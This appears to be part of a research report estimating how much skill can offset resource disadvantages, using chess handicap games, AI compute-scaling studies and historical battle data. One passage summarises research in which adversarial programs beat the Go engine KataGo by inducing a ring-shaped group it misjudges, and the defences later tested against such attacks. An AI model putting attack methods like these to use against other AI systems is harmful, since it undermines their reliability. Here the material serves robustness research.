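A player doesn't always need much intelligence to play optimally. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that computing the poker strategy took 68 days on 4,800 processors, but a simple program can follow it. In General Lotto, B only needs a random number generator. A less intelligent side can therefore protect itself against a more intelligent one by buying, copying or looking up a good strategy, if someone has found one.

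The optimal strategy protects the player who uses it from exploitation, but it may not take full advantage of an opponent's errors. To win more than the value of the game, A usually has to depart from optimal play to target B's habits, as chess engines tuned to exploit people do. If A misjudges those habits, A becomes exploitable.

The ceiling depends on three conditions that rarely hold outside games. The contest must be zero-sum and have only two sides, since the guarantee fails if a third party can join A. B must also know every move A could make. A new weapon, or an unguarded way into a network, changes the game and its value, so B's old strategy no longer guarantees anything. Finally, B must be able to find or copy a good strategy. Nobody has computed one for a war or for competition between companies, so in those contests the ceiling exists only in principle, and B's mistakes may be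 very large.

### Allocation that compounds

In a Blotto game, each side allocates its resources once, but investors reinvest what they win, so even a slight advantage in allocation can eventually overcome a large deficit. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the basic case in 1956. If a coin lands heads with probability p above 50%, someone who can bet on it repeatedly at even odds maximizes the long-run growth rate of their wealth by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of it on heads each time.

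Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A knows this and stakes 20% of its wealth on each toss. B believes the probability is 55% and stakes 10%. After heads, A's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 and B's by 1.1. After tails, they shrink to 0.8 and 0.9 of what they were. The average change in the logarithm of R, A's wealth divided by B's, is:

0.6 × ln(1.2/1.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.0051 per toss

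A tenfold deficit is 2.3 on this scale, so A needs about 450 tosses on average to catch up with B, and about another 450 to become ten times as rich as B.

The ratios 1.2/1.1 and 0.8/0.9 equal 0.60/0.55 and 0.40/0.45, the ratios of the probabilities A and B gave to heads and tails, because the bookmaker's odds cancel out. The logarithm of relative wealth therefore grows at a rate equal to the difference in the two sides' forecast accuracy, measured by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. In 1992, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that the same rule applies in a market where traders using Kelly's method bet against one another and their bets set the prices.

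If A and B are the only traders, the price of a bet on heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. When A has a tenth of B's wealth, that price is about 55.5%, close to B's belief, so A can buy heads cheaply. As A grows richer, the price approaches 60% and A's wealth grows more slowly. The ratio of A's wealth to B's keeps growing at the same average rate because B pays nearly the correct price for heads but still buys too many bets on tails.

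The size of B's error matters much more than the size of A's initial deficit:

| B's estimate for a 60% coin | Tosses to overcome a tenfold deficit | Tosses to overcome a hundredfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 114 | 229 |
| 55% | 452 | 904 |
| 59% | 11,100 | 22,200 |

Halving B's error roughly quadruples the time, whereas making A another ten times poorer adds only as many tosses as the first tenfold deficit required. An effort multiplier has no such effect, since it stays the same however long the contest lasts. Repetition also helps a poorer A here, but it does not in a long series of battles where each side brings the same resources to every round.

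These times are averages, and luck can delay A for a long time. After 450 tosses, A has only about an even chance of being richer than B. It takes about 1,850 tosses for that chance to reach 95%.

The result also depends on three conditions. Both sides must save the same fraction of their wealth. If A spends an extra 0.5% of its wealth each round, its advantage almost disappears. A must also be free to place the bets it wants. If a bookmaker limits its stakes to 10% of its wealth, A grows no faster than B despite its better forecast. Finally, A must choose its stakes well. If it knows the true odds but stakes 40% of its wealth each time, it slowly loses money while B continues to get richer.

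In 2006, Blume and Easley showed that traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the long run if the traders can bet on every possible event, they are equally patient and their total wealth stays within bounds. If some bets are unavailable, a trader with less accurate beliefs can survive or even drive out a more accurate one, for instance by saving more because they are too optimistic about their investments.

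The figure of 450 tosses also assumes that B never learns. If B updates its estimate after every toss, giving its original 55% as much weight as 100 tosses, A needs roughly 10,000 tosses to overcome a tenfold deficit. A lasting advantage therefore requires a supply of new questions on which A is more accurate, as in markets that keep changing.

Time is the other constraint. At one bet per trading day, 450 rounds take less than two years, but at one every four years, as for a presidential election, they take 1,800 years. A poor side that allocates better can therefore become rich in financial markets, where it can place many bets and keep its winnings, long before it could through wars or elections.

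## What handicap games between engines and people measure

The examples so far have used invented numbers for A's advantage. Games can supply real ones, because we know exactly what each side starts with and people can play the same game thousands of times.

### Separating the multiplier from the exponent

With equal resources, A's odds of winning are a^m to one, so a win rate alone can't separate a from m. If A wins 91% of games, its multiplier could be 10 in a contest with m = 1, 100 in a noisier contest, or only 1.8 in a very decisive one. The three cases give different results once A has to play with fewer resources:

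| Multiplier a | Exponent m | R = 1 | R = 1/2 | R = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 91% | 88% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 83% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 4 | 91% | 38% | 0.1% |

The logarithm of A's odds is m × ln(a) + m × ln(R). Its graph against ln(R) is a straight line with slope m that crosses zero at R = 1/a, where the chances are even. The handicap that makes the game even therefore gives a, and how quickly A's chances change around that handicap gives m. Two handicaps are enough to calculate a and m, but we need at least a third to check that the line is straight.

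In a traditional chess handicap called giving "odds", the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, such as a knight in "knight odds". By convention a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides its king. An engine without its queen has 30 points, so R is 0.77.

### One amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), by the blogger titotal, describes a series of handicap games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal had an estimated FIDE (international chess federation) rating of about 1100, against about 3550 for Stockfish. The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of titotal's odds of winning.

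| Stockfish plays without | Points | titotal's results | Chance of winning | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None (calculated from ratings) | 1 in 1.3 million | −14.1 |
| A rook | 5 | 1 win in about 50 games | 2% | −3.9 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins in 4 games | 50% | 0 |
| A queen | 9 | 9 wins in 10 games | 90% | 2.2 |

The game was even when Stockfish had 33 points of material against titotal's 39. If points measure effort, Stockfish's multiplier over titotal was only 39/33, or 1.18. A multiplier that small can still give an engine a large advantage when m is large. With m at about 84, it gives Stockfish odds of 1.3 million to one at equal material.

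However, the slope varies widely. titotal's log-odds rise by 3.9 over the one point between a rook and two bishops, but by only 0.7 per point between two bishops and a queen. In the ratio form, m would be about 130 over the first interval and 23 over the second.

Part of this difference may be luck. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true chance of winning between 7% and 93%, and titotal got the 2% figure by playing until the first win. A constant slope of 1.5 per point would give chances of 5%, 19% and 96%, and there are too few games to rule that out.

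The conventional piece values are also a poor measure of resources at the start of a game. titotal found that the extra rook sat in its corner during the opening, while Stockfish played on nearly equal terms elsewhere on the board. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), from the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, uses different values for handicap games, with a rook worth 4.6 points, a pair of bishops 7 and a queen 9. With these values, titotal's log-odds rise by 1.6 per point in the first interval and 1.1 in the second, which is much closer to a straight line.

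titotal also quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now helps to run Leela's handicap engines, on how much a knight is worth at different levels of play. Kaufman estimates the rating gap at which a missing knight makes the game even. The multiplier is the same in every case, 39/36 or about 1.08, but the rating gap tells us how often the stronger player would win at equal material. From these two numbers we can calculate m:

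| Weaker player | Rating gap that a knight offsets | Stronger player's odds at equal material | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 72 |
| Rated 1800 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 43 |
| Rated 1400 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 29 |
| Rated 1100 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 22 |
| Rated 900 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 14 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 4 |

These are one expert's rough estimates, but they suggest that m differs about twentyfold between children and masters. Kaufman's explanation is that weak players are more likely to blunder a piece back. This supports treating the decisiveness exponent as a description of how well both sides play. It also means an exponent measured among amateurs is a poor guide to a contest between experts.

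### Engines trained to play at a handicap

Engines that people have adapted to handicaps do far better than Stockfish, which was not built to play without a queen. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela's developers trained a network on knight-handicap games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The older engine Komodo Dragon had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-handicap matches against grandmasters.

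Leela had two more successes in 2025. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), it beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz, playing without one of its knights. In November it played a tournament against strong players in Jerusalem, mostly without a rook. The table also includes results from a public challenge in March 2026, in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. Draws count as half a win.

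| Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | Lenderman | 83% |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 88% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem field, average rating 2166 | 71% |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | Five games in Jerusalem | 50% |
| Queen for knight | 3 min, or slightly less plus 1–2 s | International masters and a grandmaster | Over 86% |
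| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Felix Xie, international master | 56% |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 41% |

The Jerusalem games are the most careful test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the organizers offered prize money and most players used real boards. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-handicap games, drew 8 and lost 5. It played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2321.

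In those rook-handicap games, no one beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's analysis. Some people lost with 90–92%. As in the ceiling-minus-error model, Leela, the side with fewer resources, could win only if its opponent made mistakes, but at this level a few small ones were enough.

Leela also earned a higher rating against titled players, 2417, which is about 100 points above its overall rating. A player of fixed strength should get roughly the same rating against any group of opponents. Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference to draws. The engine plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

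The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than half of 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the engine. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Practice helped, so the handicap that makes a game even depends on how well the human knows the engine.

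By December 2025, Leela's handicap bots had played over a million games on the chess site Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts the results by handicap, time limit and player rating. It fits a logistic curve to them to estimate the rating at which a human has an even chance for each handicap. This is the same identification method, except that it varies the opponent's skill instead of the pieces.

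The author suspects that these ratings are a couple of hundred points too high. People who win consistently tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who lose keep trying. Some players also copy the engine's fast pace, and one player contributed more than a thousand games to a single rating group. A commenter with a blitz rating of around 2470 needed about 70 games to get above 50% at the queen handicap. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary chess games, won on about the ninth attempt when Leela started without both bishops and both knights.

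### Modeling the opponent's mistakes

Stockfish and Leela are both superhuman at ordinary chess, and Stockfish won a match between them in April 2025. But Leela is much stronger than Stockfish when playing humans without its queen. With a Lichess rating of about 1600, titotal won 90% of games against Stockfish at this handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated in early 2024 that a player needed a rating of about 1800 for an even chance against Leela. By that estimate, someone rated 1600 would have won about 24% of the time. The time limits and samples differ, but luck is unlikely to account for a gap this wide.

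Ordinary engines search for moves that work against the best reply. Suppose an engine has lost its queen and can choose between a quiet move that loses slowly to any competent play and a trap that loses immediately to one difficult reply but wins if the opponent misses it. A search that assumes perfect replies will choose the quiet move, but the trap is much better if human opponents miss the difficult reply 40% of the time.

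Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a way to build such mistakes into the search. The engine examines its own moves as usual. For the opponent's moves, it stops updating its preferences after a small number of looks and continues to sample replies in the same proportions. A reply that looks attractive at first but turns out to be a blunder therefore remains a possibility. These are Leela's winning percentages against a fixed opponent at the queen handicap:

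| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that allows for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the engine do worse, because it found the refutations of its own best traps. An effort multiplier that grows with intelligence could not produce this result. When the engine searched 20,000 positions per move, changing only its assumption about the opponent multiplied its odds of winning by 13.

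This is better allocation of the same resources. Leela's developers say that avoiding forced exchanges matters at every handicap, while the human strategy is to seek exchanges. When titotal had an extra queen, each exchange made the advantage proportionally larger. Trading off all the knights and bishops turns 39 points against 30 into 27 against 18, so Stockfish's R falls from 0.77 to 0.67. The gap stays at nine points, which suggests that the ratio of material matters in chess as well as the difference.

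However, Joshi reports that an engine that expects weak replies may choose objectively bad moves, and that this worsens its play in ordinary games against itself. Trying to exploit an opponent's errors also makes the engine exploitable. An engine's multiplier therefore depends on its opponent and on how accurately it predicts that opponent's errors. A fixed multiplier measured with Stockfish would have seriously underestimated what a machine could do when playing without a queen.

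We don't know how much more engines can improve at handicap play. Joshi credits the new search with a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman reports about another 100 from a new network at several large handicaps, measured mainly against simulated humans. The break-even handicaps above are therefore lower bounds on what an engine could give away. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also points out that Leela learned from a model of many people's combined play, so in principle it could improve further by studying its opponent's past games.

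### Thinking time as a second handicap

Most of Leela's famous results come from fast games, in which the human has an extra piece but very little time, while Leela needs only a second or two per move. In early 2024, its developers estimated its FIDE rating at the knight handicap as 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet games, with one minute per player plus one second per move, it won 178, drew 2 and lost none.

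In rook-handicap games, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against elite grandmasters but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed in both, so the difference of about 600 points mainly reflects how much time the humans had. In a 60-move game, a human player had two hours in Jerusalem and about five minutes in blitz.

That is 24 times as much thinking time. If we treat time as the resource, a gain of 600 points corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1 in the ratio form, and the usual estimate for ordinary chess, 500 points, corresponds to about 0.9. Both are rough, and the two sets of games had different players, but these exponents are far below the values of m we calculated for material. The same game can be very decisive in one resource and much less so in another.

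Nakamura's 14–2 defeat therefore doesn't show how a grandmaster with plenty of time to think would do against an engine missing a knight. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the break-even rating for slow games at about 2600 for a knight and 2400 for a rook. The first figure is partly a guess, since Leela played only two knight-handicap games in Jerusalem, winning both.

### Computing power as the resource

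In contests between AI systems, researchers can vary computing power instead of pieces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A network with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the time.

This is the ratio form with m = 1. Jones compares it to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. This game is the patent race from the start of this report, with strategies in place of designs. The result became a popular reason to expect m = 1 more generally, but Jones says the similarity to the game may be a coincidence.

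In fact, m was a little higher even in Hex. Jones's fitted curve rises by 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Since such an increase is worth 400 × m points, m is 1.25. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put it at about 1.3 from Jones's data. Later work found lower exponents in other games:

| Contest | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent m | Chance of winning with twice the compute |
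|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied the single-player video games Starpilot and Craftax. They had pairs of AI agents play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Their scaling laws predicted results for training runs up to a hundred times larger than the runs they were fitted to.

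These slopes also affect how we interpret better algorithms. Suppose a new training method adds 150 Elo points without using more compute. That gain is equivalent to an effort multiplier of 2 in Hex and almost 5 in Connect Four, where compute is less decisive. To work out how many times more compute a rival would need to keep up, we have to know the game's slope as well as the Elo gain.

The power law can also fail. In Connect Four it stops holding as the networks approach perfect play, which more compute can't improve. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks became weaker beyond a certain size in Checkers and Oware. The large networks got better at late-game positions, which were unusually common in their training data, but worse at more important early positions.

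AI agents that work on a task for a long time depart from the power law in a different way. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with the simple benchmark of making independent attempts and keeping the best one. As in an innovation tournament, this benchmark gives m = 1, or 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Four agent systems could use up to 100 million tokens (units of text) on each of 14 programming and research problems. Several systems initially improved faster than the benchmark, but with results pooled across tasks, all four were improving more slowly than it by the largest budgets.

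Liu and colleagues could therefore improve results by dividing the same budget differently. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. At 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the 264-point gain is equivalent to using about 4.6 times as many tokens. On programming-contest problems, leading human contestants kept improving for days and overtook agents that had levelled off, including one running GPT-5.6-Sol. The exponent for an agent's thinking time varied, and for the best humans it rose as they learned about the problem.

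Making an engine stronger may not visibly improve its results against a weak opponent. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that playing strength can rise without limit while win rates cannot. If two engines are 1,000 and 100,000 times as strong as a human, they beat the human 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, but the stronger engine beats the weaker one 99% of the time. In games without a handicap, more computing power makes little difference against a grandmaster, because a cheap phone can already win, but it makes a large difference between two top engines.

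### When strength is not a single number

All of these calculations assume that each player has one strength, which determines its chances against everyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a clear exception in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they were poor Go players. They typically induced KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which it wrongly treated as safe until they captured it.

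*Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that Tony Wang, a researcher and novice Go player, convincingly beat one of the adversaries. KataGo can beat top professionals, so the three players form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The ratio form does not allow such a cycle. If the adversary's odds against KataGo are 32 to one and KataGo's odds against a novice are 1,000 to one, the adversary should have odds of 32,000 to one against the novice.

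We can't express the adversarial program's advantage over KataGo as a general effort multiplier, because it comes from detailed information about one opponent. The researchers let the program query KataGo's network while searching for moves. Against the novice, the program had no comparable information and little ordinary skill.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others, and trained new adversaries against each:

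- Against KataGo's own updated network from May 2024, a new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers then trained a defender through nine rounds of attack and defense. A new adversary that used less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
- They also built an engine with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Scientific American reports that an adversary beat it 78% of the time.

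More computing power during play can almost eliminate one weakness in the defender but leave another open. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary with the 81% win rate won 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, eight times as many as before. But another adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, still won 42% when the defender examined 65,536.

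The KataGo project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Higher average strength does not guarantee resistance to this kind of attack, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new architecture alone to prevent it.

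## What battle data measure

Battles are closer than board games to the contests where being smarter would matter most, but researchers can't set each army's resources in advance or repeat a battle. They have to reconstruct those resources from records, and they can study only the battles that commanders chose to fight.

### Exponents from two periods

In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), the economist Sung-Ha Hwang made the most direct attempt to fit contest success functions to battles. Hwang used 315 European battles from a 1908 compilation and a set of Second World War engagements from the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Hwang calls the European battles seventeenth-century, although about a third belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 men.

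To compare the ratio and difference forms, Hwang built a function that contains both. A's odds of winning are:

exp( κ / (1 − ρ) × (x_A^(1−ρ) − x_B^(1−ρ)) )

At ρ = 0 this is the difference form with slope κ, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes the ratio form with exponent κ. The value of ρ determines how many troops an army must add to keep pace with a growing enemy. Suppose 20,000 men face 10,000, and the smaller army gains 1,000. To keep the same chance of winning, the larger army needs another 1,000 men at ρ = 0, about 1,400 at ρ = 0.5 and 2,000 at ρ = 1.

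The table gives Hwang's estimates for the ratio form and what they imply for an army with a two-to-one advantage over an equally good opponent.

| | European battles | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of effort | Number of troops | Dupuy's "combat power" |
| Observations | 315 | 188 |
| Exponent m (standard error) | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.42 (0.68) |
| Odds at two to one | 1.6 to one | 10.7 to one |
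| Chance of winning at two to one | 62% | 91% |
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 68% | 84% |

In the older battles, the ratio form fits clearly better than the difference form. Hwang's estimate of ρ is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with 1 but not with 0. The recorded outcomes are about 300,000 times as likely under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form, although the ratio form predicts only seven more battles correctly. The difference form fits poorly because it uses the same slope for armies of every size. With Hwang's slope, 100,000 men have a 73% chance of beating 50,000, but 2,000 have only a 50.5% chance of beating 1,000.

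Hwang could not make this comparison for the Second World War, because Dupuy's data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power and the difference form needs the amount for each side. In *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2012) returned to battles from the same two periods to study how countries divide resources between arms and productive investment.

The two sets of data measure effort differently, so they do not show that war became five times as decisive. Combat power is a score that accounts for weapons and circumstances as well as troops, whereas the older records give only troop numbers. Errors in measuring effort usually pull the estimated exponent towards zero, because a win by a smaller but stronger army looks like an upset. The older battles would therefore tend to give a lower exponent even if warfare had not changed.

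The modern estimate is also less precise than it looks. The highest and lowest power ratios, 7.54 and 0.1326, are reciprocals, and the median is exactly 1. This suggests that the 188 observations are 94 engagements, each entered once from each side. If so, the standard error should be about 1.0.

### Dupuy's multiplier

Hwang allows for skill by adding a term for each army to the logarithm of the odds. The term acts as a weight outside the exponent m, so its equivalent in troops depends on m. If an army's skill doubles its odds, that is equivalent to having 2.7 times as many troops at m = 0.70, but only 1.2 times as much combat power at m = 3.42.

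Dupuy tried to estimate the multiplier. He studied 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943–44 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought better. *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness* (Hartley, Posen and colleagues, 1991) explains that his measure covers the human factors that lead some troops to stand and fight while others run. Dupuy's model predicts a result from the two sides' men, weapons and circumstances, and he attributes any difference between the predicted and actual results to relative combat effectiveness.

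The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy as saying that German soldiers, man for man, inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered, whether they were attacking or defending and whether they won or lost. How many extra troops that advantage is worth depends on how armies fight. Under Lanchester's "square law", where every soldier can fire at any enemy, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers, so the advantage is worth having √1.5, or about 1.22, times as many troops. Under the "linear law", where soldiers cannot concentrate their fire, it is worth having 1.5 times as many.

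Dupuy inferred his multiplier from the results of those engagements, so it cannot explain why the Germans did well in them. Anything his model leaves out or measures badly, such as a supply shortage, will look like a difference in skill. Chess ratings also come from results, but they predict new games. A combat multiplier likewise needs to predict the results of engagements that were not used to estimate it.

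Hartley and colleagues tried to predict troop effectiveness from social statistics. They measured how well many statistics, including electricity production, infant mortality and the number of pigs, matched the effectiveness of German forces against American, British and Russian forces in both world wars. Industrialization fit best, and their equations implied that American troops were about 1.75 times as effective as Soviet ones. But three opponents in two wars make only six pairings, and if enough statistics are tried, some will match six averages by chance. Hartley and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study and acknowledge that no reliable empirical measure of troop quality existed.

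Historians also disagree about the German advantage. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a 2014 collection on Allied troops in North Africa and Italy reports that many younger scholars are reassessing that advantage, partly because earlier writers often relied on the testimony of German generals.

### Leadership, morale and surprise

*On the Production of Victory* (2002; journal version 2003), by the economists Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, covers a much longer period, with battles from 1600 to 1973. The data come from Dupuy's earlier organization, HERO, whose historians scored the two sides on qualities such as leadership and morale.

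Jia and Skaperdas (2011) reproduce the estimates in *Technologies of Conflict*. On average, the attacker had 2.2 times the defender's force. Raising that ratio from 2.2 to 3.2 adds about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. The last column of the table uses this figure to convert each advantage into an equivalent increase in the force ratio, on the rough assumption that each increase of one has the same effect.

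| Attacker's advantage | Gain in chance of winning | Force ratio with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 45 points | 10.9 to one |
| Morale | 27 points | 7.4 to one |
| Intelligence | 26 points | 7.2 to one |
| Logistics | 20 points | 6.1 to one |
| Surprise | 14 points | 4.9 to one |

"Intelligence" here means information about the enemy. Training and technology had no detectable effect. Rotte and Schmidt emphasize that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period. By this conversion, however, better leadership has the same effect as a fivefold increase in force, which is far larger than Dupuy's multiplier.

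The leadership estimate is probably too high, because the historians knew who had won when they scored the commanders. Jia and Skaperdas cite a defense of the data by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who argue that hindsight would have produced very strong correlations between these qualities and victory, whereas few are significant. That is some reassurance about the scores in general, but less about leadership, which is easy to attribute to a winner and has the strongest relationship with victory in Rotte and Schmidt's results.

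### Biddle's objection to a fixed multiplier

These models treat skill and numbers as separate contributions, but the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that they interact. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers, on technology and on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics an army uses. He considers force employment the key to modern battles. Troops who disperse, use cover and coordinate their movements with supporting fire give the enemy few targets, so extra enemy guns harm them less than they harm troops who advance in the open. Superior numbers can therefore range from decisive to almost irrelevant, depending on how the opposing army fights.

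In the ratio form, we could represent this by letting m depend on how the armies fight. Suppose m is 2 if an outnumbered side A fights in the open and 0.5 if it uses cover well. Against three times its numbers, cover raises A's chance from 10% to 37%, the same gain as an effort multiplier of 2.3 with m held at 2. Against ten times its numbers, cover is equivalent to a multiplier of 5.6, and against equal numbers it makes no difference. No fixed multiplier can reproduce this pattern, and a regression can detect it only if it lets the effect of numbers vary with skill.

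### Generals choose their battles

The Italian campaign shows how hard it is to estimate such an interaction. The Dupuy Institute's *The Performance of Armies in Italy, 1943-44* (2019) gives the results of American and British attacks on German forces at different force ratios. We can roughly calculate the exponent and the break-even force ratio from these results, using the same method as for the chess handicaps.

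| | American attacks | British attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Won at less than two to one | 23 of 48 | 4 of 9 |
| Won at more than two to one | 12 of 14 | 19 of 30 |
| Won overall | 56% | 59% |
| Implied exponent m | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Break-even force ratio | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The British won slightly more often overall, but only because they usually attacked with a larger advantage, which win rates alone don't show. The Americans made 77% of their attacks with less than a two-to-one advantage, compared with 23% for the British.

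The gap between the exponents looks like the kind of interaction Biddle describes, but with so few battles it could easily be due to chance. The gap also depends on which battles are included. The table leaves out 18 limited attacks and similar actions, of which the attackers won only one. Including them would reduce the British exponent to about 0.1.

The Germans were defending, so the break-even ratio reflects the advantage of defending as well as German skill. A reader of the Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based on Casualty Effectiveness in Italy 1943-1944* (2019) objected that casualties should favor troops in prepared positions uphill. The institute replied that this was too simple for division-sized engagements, often fought on fronts of 10 kilometers or more. German attacks would help separate skill from the defender's advantage, but the data include only 18, of which the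 Germans won five.

Commanders' choices about when to fight can also bias estimates of the exponent. Suppose the true exponent is 3, so that an army outnumbered two to one normally has an 11% chance of winning. If such armies fight only when good ground or good troops raise their chance to at least 30%, they will win at least 30% of their recorded battles. Someone who knows only the army sizes would then estimate an exponent of 1.2 or less.

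### What counts as effort

Even for battles that took place, nobody observes effort directly. Jia and colleagues note that researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, and they list morale, intelligence and logistics among the important resources that are difficult to quantify. They too use "intelligence" to mean military intelligence. An army's general cleverness is even harder to measure, and historians have not scored it.

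The result can also affect the effort. A commander may send reserves to a battle that is going badly, or hold them back once victory is certain. The records would then show large forces in defeats and small ones in victories, which would make troop numbers look less useful than they are. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to be a bigger problem in small engagements than in large battles. Jia had the same problem with basketball, where coaches rest their best players once a game is decided. He excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and games near the end of the season.

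A standard remedy is to find something that changes the size of an army but has no other effect on the battle. This is difficult. Bad weather, for example, can delay reinforcements, but it also slows the attack.

Video games avoid some of these problems because the computer records every unit. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, analyzed 19,229 battles from a single month in a virtual world. A function of the relative difference in forces, the gap in proportion to their size, fit best. This supports Hwang's finding that relative numbers matter more than absolute ones, but favors a different curve. Players can still choose their battles, and a large sample does not remove the resulting selection bias.

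### Curves that differ only at the extremes

Researchers also have trouble telling similar curves apart. The logit model uses the logistic curve, which gives the ratio form when effort enters as a logarithm. The probit model uses the cumulative normal curve. Jia and colleagues call the two practically indistinguishable with data. They cite a 1965 comparison in which probit did considerably better on three data sets and a 1966 comparison in which logit did better on all six data sets. A later survey concluded that a decisive test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Jia found that probit did best on basketball results.

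The choice hardly matters for ordinary battles, but it matters enormously for extreme ones. If we match the two curves at equal strength, using Hwang's exponent for the Second World War, they give these chances to the weaker side:

| Strength of the weaker side | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| Half its rival's | 9% | 7% |
| A tenth of its rival's | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2.5 million |

The most unequal engagement in Hwang's modern data had a power ratio of 7.5 to one, and most were far more even. Both curves could therefore fit the battles about equally well and still give values that differ by a factor of a thousand for our running example at R = 1/10.

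### The range of human skill

The differences in skill are small too. Dupuy's casualty figure implies a German multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.5, and Hartley and colleagues forecast 1.75 for American troops. The doubtful figure for leadership is only about 5, half the break-even multiplier at R = 1/10.

Small multipliers are hard to detect, let alone to distinguish from other effects of skill. At m = 0.70, a multiplier of 1.2 raises an army's chance against an equal force from 50% to 53%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,900 battles, even if all else were equal, and the HERO data contain only about 660.

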